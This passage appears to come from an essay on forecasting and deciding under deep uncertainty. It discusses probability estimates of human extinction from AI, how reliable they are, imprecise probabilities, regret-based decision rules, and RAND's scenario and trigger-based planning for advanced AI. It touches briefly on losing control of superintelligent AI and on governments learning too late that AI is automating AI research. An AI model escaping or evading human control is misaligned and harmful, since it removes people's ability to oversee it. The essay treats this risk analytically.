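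In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) applied the criticism to trend extrapolation. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain interface, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that such devices would be as fast as speech by 2020. Neither exponential nor linear extrapolation gives that date. Growing twentyfold every four years, the rate would have matched speech by about 2013, while adding 9.5 bits a minute each year would have brought it to only about four words a minute by 2020. Nordmann thought that the enthusiasts and the people who debated their forecast ignored how much concentration the devices required.

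In 2023 researchers in California reported that an implant had let a paralysed woman communicate at 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. The implant picked up her attempts to speak, not her thoughts. Nordmann was right to distrust the date, but people who had already thought about who should control brain data had not wasted their time.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculative ethics in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008). She argued that if ethicists could discuss only technologies that were already likely, research would go ahead without ethical guidance. People can also use an unlikely case to work out what they value. Her defence works best when the discussion stays conditional. An ethicist can ask what would follow from an end to ageing without estimating its probability, but a government that wants to fund preparations for it has to ask whether it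 is likely enough to matter.

### Estimates of extinction from AI

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what a sensible estimate would look like. He quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10 percent "not unreasonable" but said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

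Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had already argued that governments should not use these probabilities. A forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic by counting similar past events, by deriving it from a reliable model, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for AI existential risk. Past accidents and extinctions provide little evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Nobody has a model of AI comparable to those for asteroids, where astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would ruin harvests worldwide.

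That leaves only judgement, and careful people disagree widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The table shows their estimates.

| Group | A quarter were at or below | Median | A quarter were at or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

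Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records could show which forecaster to believe. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first would need about a trillion questions to be reasonably sure of a better Brier score. With a logarithmic scoring rule, the first would need about 100 million.

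These numbers are so large because the two forecasters disagree on only one question in 100. A test with only rare events would be much shorter. Suppose it had 300 independent questions, each about an event with a true chance of one in a million, and none of the events occurred. The forecaster who said 1 percent every time would have given that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, while the other would have given it nearly 100 percent.

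Harford describes a new project, involving Philip Tetlock, on questions closer to this kind. AI systems forecast the chance that AI will cause disasters of different sizes, starting with the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of small disasters, but can't be sure that skill at predicting them carries over to extinction. The systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

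Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, on political grounds, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a guess isn't one. They don't object to companies or researchers using forecasts, and they think governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. For extinction risk, they want policies that suit a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

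One reader asked why those policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they expect restrictions to increase the risk, but nobody can measure that effect any better than the risk itself. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't follow from the numbers being unreliable, and someone who puts more weight on preventing disasters could place the burden elsewhere.

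Another reader pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction from AI by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives on average. This holds whether the total risk is 1 percent or 30 percent, but it depends on the 0.1 figure, which nobody has measured either. Gowers had joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be.

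Narayanan and Kapoor have since written more about the future. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Grouping AI with them is a choice of reference class, even without a number attached, and people can dispute it as they dispute Hanson's.

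### Numbers that come from numbers

Yudkowsky treats the laws of probability as binding on all reasoning, but he thinks people should often leave the numbers out. In *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008), he wrote that "numbers should come from numbers" and pointed out that nobody catches a ball by calculating probabilities for where it will land. Turning a feeling into a number can help people notice that their beliefs are inconsistent. But a person who calls a feeling "one in a thousand" has no reason to expect such events to happen once in a thousand times.

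Yudkowsky objected to a conference talk about the Large Hadron Collider that used the same reasoning as Ord and colleagues. The speaker guessed that the chance of a flaw in the safety case, and the chance of disaster given a flaw, were each at least one in 1,000. Yudkowsky accepted that the safety case might be wrong, but thought the invented figures made the argument seem more authoritative than it was. He also thought they could lead people to believe that another physics paper might settle the matter, although the same doubt would apply to any paper. He preferred to debate a general rule, such as whether to ban every experiment that nobody can prove safe. Debating a general rule makes people think of more cases, but they would still need some idea of how often apparently safe experiments go wrong.

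A number can also mislead listeners. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) notes that most probabilities the public sees, such as the chance of rain or of surviving an operation, come from an established procedure. When an AI researcher gives a 20 percent chance of extinction, listeners may assume that this figure also comes from one. Forecasters can avoid most of the harm by saying how they arrived at the number.

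### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Someone who declines to state a probability still has to decide what to do. Suppose a government can spend 1 unit of money to prevent a possible loss of 50 units. On average, spending pays if the loss has more than a 2 percent chance of happening, since 0.02 × 50 = 1. If the government keeps the money without estimating the chance, the result is the same as if it had judged the chance to be below 2 percent.

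In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander describes the common mistake of arguing that because nobody can tell what will happen, everything will be fine. He accuses the economist Tyler Cowen of making it. Cowen had written that nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, that extinction from AI was a "distant possibility" like every other imagined future, and that people should "take the plunge".

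Alexander replied with the example of an alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not be a reason to relax. Listing 99 harmless things the aliens might do wouldn't make the chance of harm 1 percent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely. If Cowen was relying on a base rate of inventions that had not killed everyone, Alexander could offer a different one, that of more intelligent human species replacing less intelligent ones.

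Elsewhere in his post, Cowen argued that the unusually stable world people had grown up in was ending anyway, so they could choose only whether to gain something from the upheaval, not whether to keep that world. He also suspected that people who argue about the distant future for long enough become too pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than the many adjustments that might prevent it. So he was comparing alternatives, not just claiming that uncertainty is safe, and his argument deserves an answer on those terms. But it still requires a judgement that going ahead is better than going more slowly, and the unpredictability he stressed applies to both.

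Alexander thinks that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. His own rule has a problem too, which Keynes pointed out in 1921. Someone who knows nothing about the colour of a book would have to give a 50 percent chance each to its being red, black and blue. These can't all be right, so ignorance alone isn't enough to determine a probability.

### Ranges of probability

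Someone who can't defend any single figure may still be able to defend a range. In the theory of imprecise probability, a person's belief can be a set of probabilities, such as every value between 0.1 and 10 percent.

Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 why a range of probabilities might describe people's beliefs better than a single number. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win a prize for drawing red than for drawing black, which suggests that they think black is less likely than red. But they would also rather win it for drawing "black or yellow" than for "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. A range explains both choices, because the chance of black is somewhere from 0 to 2/3, and someone who judges each bet by its worst case will prefer the bets with known odds.

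The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) that using ranges can also lead people to pass up a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet wins $15 if a statement is false and loses $10 if it is true. A second bet, offered right after, wins $15 if the statement is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees $5. But someone whose range for the statement runs from 10 to 80 percent may refuse both, because the first bet loses money on average at 80 percent and the second does at 10 percent. Defenders of ranges can answer that a person who knows both bets are coming should judge them together.

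Greaves uses ranges to describe what she calls cluelessness. In *Cluelessness* (2016), she distinguished a simple form from a complex one. In the simple form, the possibilities cancel out because there is no reason to think either more likely. For example, helping someone across a road might lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might not helping. In the complex form, there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. In a talk that Masrani quotes, Greaves says that keeping children in school may affect a country's later prosperity, politics and population. She expects those distant effects to matter more than the schooling itself, but can't tell whether they are good or bad.

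Greaves tentatively concludes that this favours longtermism, because lowering the risk of extinction has a clearer long-run effect than most aid. Masrani calls this argument circular and says that nobody can predict that far ahead in either case. The argument is not circular if independent evidence shows that a policy lowers the risk and that the future is worth having. But both claims are uncertain, so people may be as clueless about the long-run effects of some longtermist projects as they are about those of bed nets.

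A range of probabilities covers only the outcomes somebody has thought of. In 1928 chemists developed CFCs as safe refrigerants, neither poisonous nor flammable. Nobody gave even an imprecise probability that they would damage the ozone layer, because scientists did not discover that danger until 1974. Philosophers call this unawareness. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argued that, because of unimagined consequences, we have no good reason to call the total effect of most attempts to improve the far future positive or negative. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to count every effect until the end of time, but less so for a government that wants to avoid a particular disaster within 20 years.

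### One decision under four rules

If the chance of losing 50 lies between 0.1 and 10 percent, the average net gain from spending 1 unit to prevent it is

net gain = 50 × probability − 1

The expected net gain from acting runs from −0.95 to +4, so expected value doesn't settle whether to act. A person who acts only when every probability in the range favours it gets no answer either. A cautious person would choose the option with the better worst case, which is acting, because acting costs 1, while not acting could mean an expected loss of 5.

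Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, meaning the most by which a choice could fall short of the better one. Acting when the chance is 0.1 percent is 0.95 worse than not acting, while not acting when the chance is 10 percent is 4 worse than acting. Acting therefore minimises the largest regret. The next table shows the results for other ranges, including two from the 2022 tournament.

| Range of probabilities | Largest regret from acting | Largest regret from not acting | Advice |
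|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 10% | 0.95 | 4 | Act |
| 0.1% to 5% | 0.95 | 1.5 | Act |
| 0.1% to 3% | 0.95 | 0.5 | Don't act |
| 0.38% to 3% (the two groups' medians) | 0.81 | 0.5 | Don't act |
| 0.25% to 12% (the middle half of AI experts) | 0.88 | 5 | Act |

With only two options, the rule is to act whenever the midpoint of the range is above 2 percent. The midpoint of the original range, 0.1 to 10 percent, is 5.05 percent, so a person who follows the rule behaves exactly like someone who gave that figure as their probability. The decision depends mostly on the upper end of the range, which is often the least reliable part. It also depends on using a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 1 percent, and the person would not act.

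If the government can do part of the work for part of the cost and benefit, the best choice under the rule is to do 81 percent of it. This limits the largest regret to 0.77, whichever end of the range is right.

Some people apply the regret rule to actual outcomes instead of averages. If the disaster would have happened, not acting is worse than acting by 49. If it would not have happened, acting is worse by 1. The rule then requires acting even when the chance of disaster is one in a billion, which brings back Pascal's mugging.

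### Robust decisions and scenarios

When people cannot agree on a model or its probabilities, they face deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, developed robust decision making for this situation and described it in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with a plan and test it in hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, then for changes that would make it less vulnerable. Until then, people don't need to discuss whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the cost of the changes.

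RAND researchers used the method for a water agency east of Los Angeles. The agency's plan did badly when three things happened together: rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut imported supplies by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. It could then compare ways of preparing for that combination, including plans that added new measures only if supplies ran low. Nobody had to agree on a probability for each future, but the analysts still had to choose which futures to simulate, and a plan that does well in all of those may fail in one they left out.

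In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts about AI to build scenarios instead of arguing about exact dates. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and the researchers think governments should prepare for the early arrival of advanced AI in the same way. Language models drafted most of the report's text under the researchers' direction.

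Harford gives another reason to use scenarios. In the era of mainframe computers, planners at a large manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They gave little thought to whether people would get that power from mainframes or smaller machines such as laptops and game consoles. Even with a perfect forecast of total demand, the company would not have known what to build.

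Sarma and colleagues want governments to match the timing of each policy to the evidence it needs.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | When tests show a dangerous ability, before companies release the system |
| Research and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever date people expect |
| Jobs and training | When effects appear in the labour market, with support programmes set up in advance |

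They also recommend specific triggers for reassessing plans that assume slow progress, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. Forecasters should also state how a policy would change the outcome, because a government that knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still doesn't know whether it can do anything about it.

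A trigger in this sense starts a review, not an automatic response. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI has already passed many milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them led to a dramatic change in policy. People can't fully specify in advance what a milestone will mean or how they should respond. But a government that promises only a review can always decide that the milestone didn't matter. It could guard against this by writing down in advance who will conduct the review, by when, and what they would need to find to leave the policy unchanged.

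In another RAND paper, which Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*, Sarma and colleagues similarly advise the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. They suggest, for example, emergency plans for AI crises and tools for verifying international agreements. These could be useful on many timelines, but they take time to build, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within a few years. Sarma and colleagues accept that many would not be ready on the shortest timelines. Governments might also learn too late that AI had begun to automate most AI research, because the companies doing it hold the best data.
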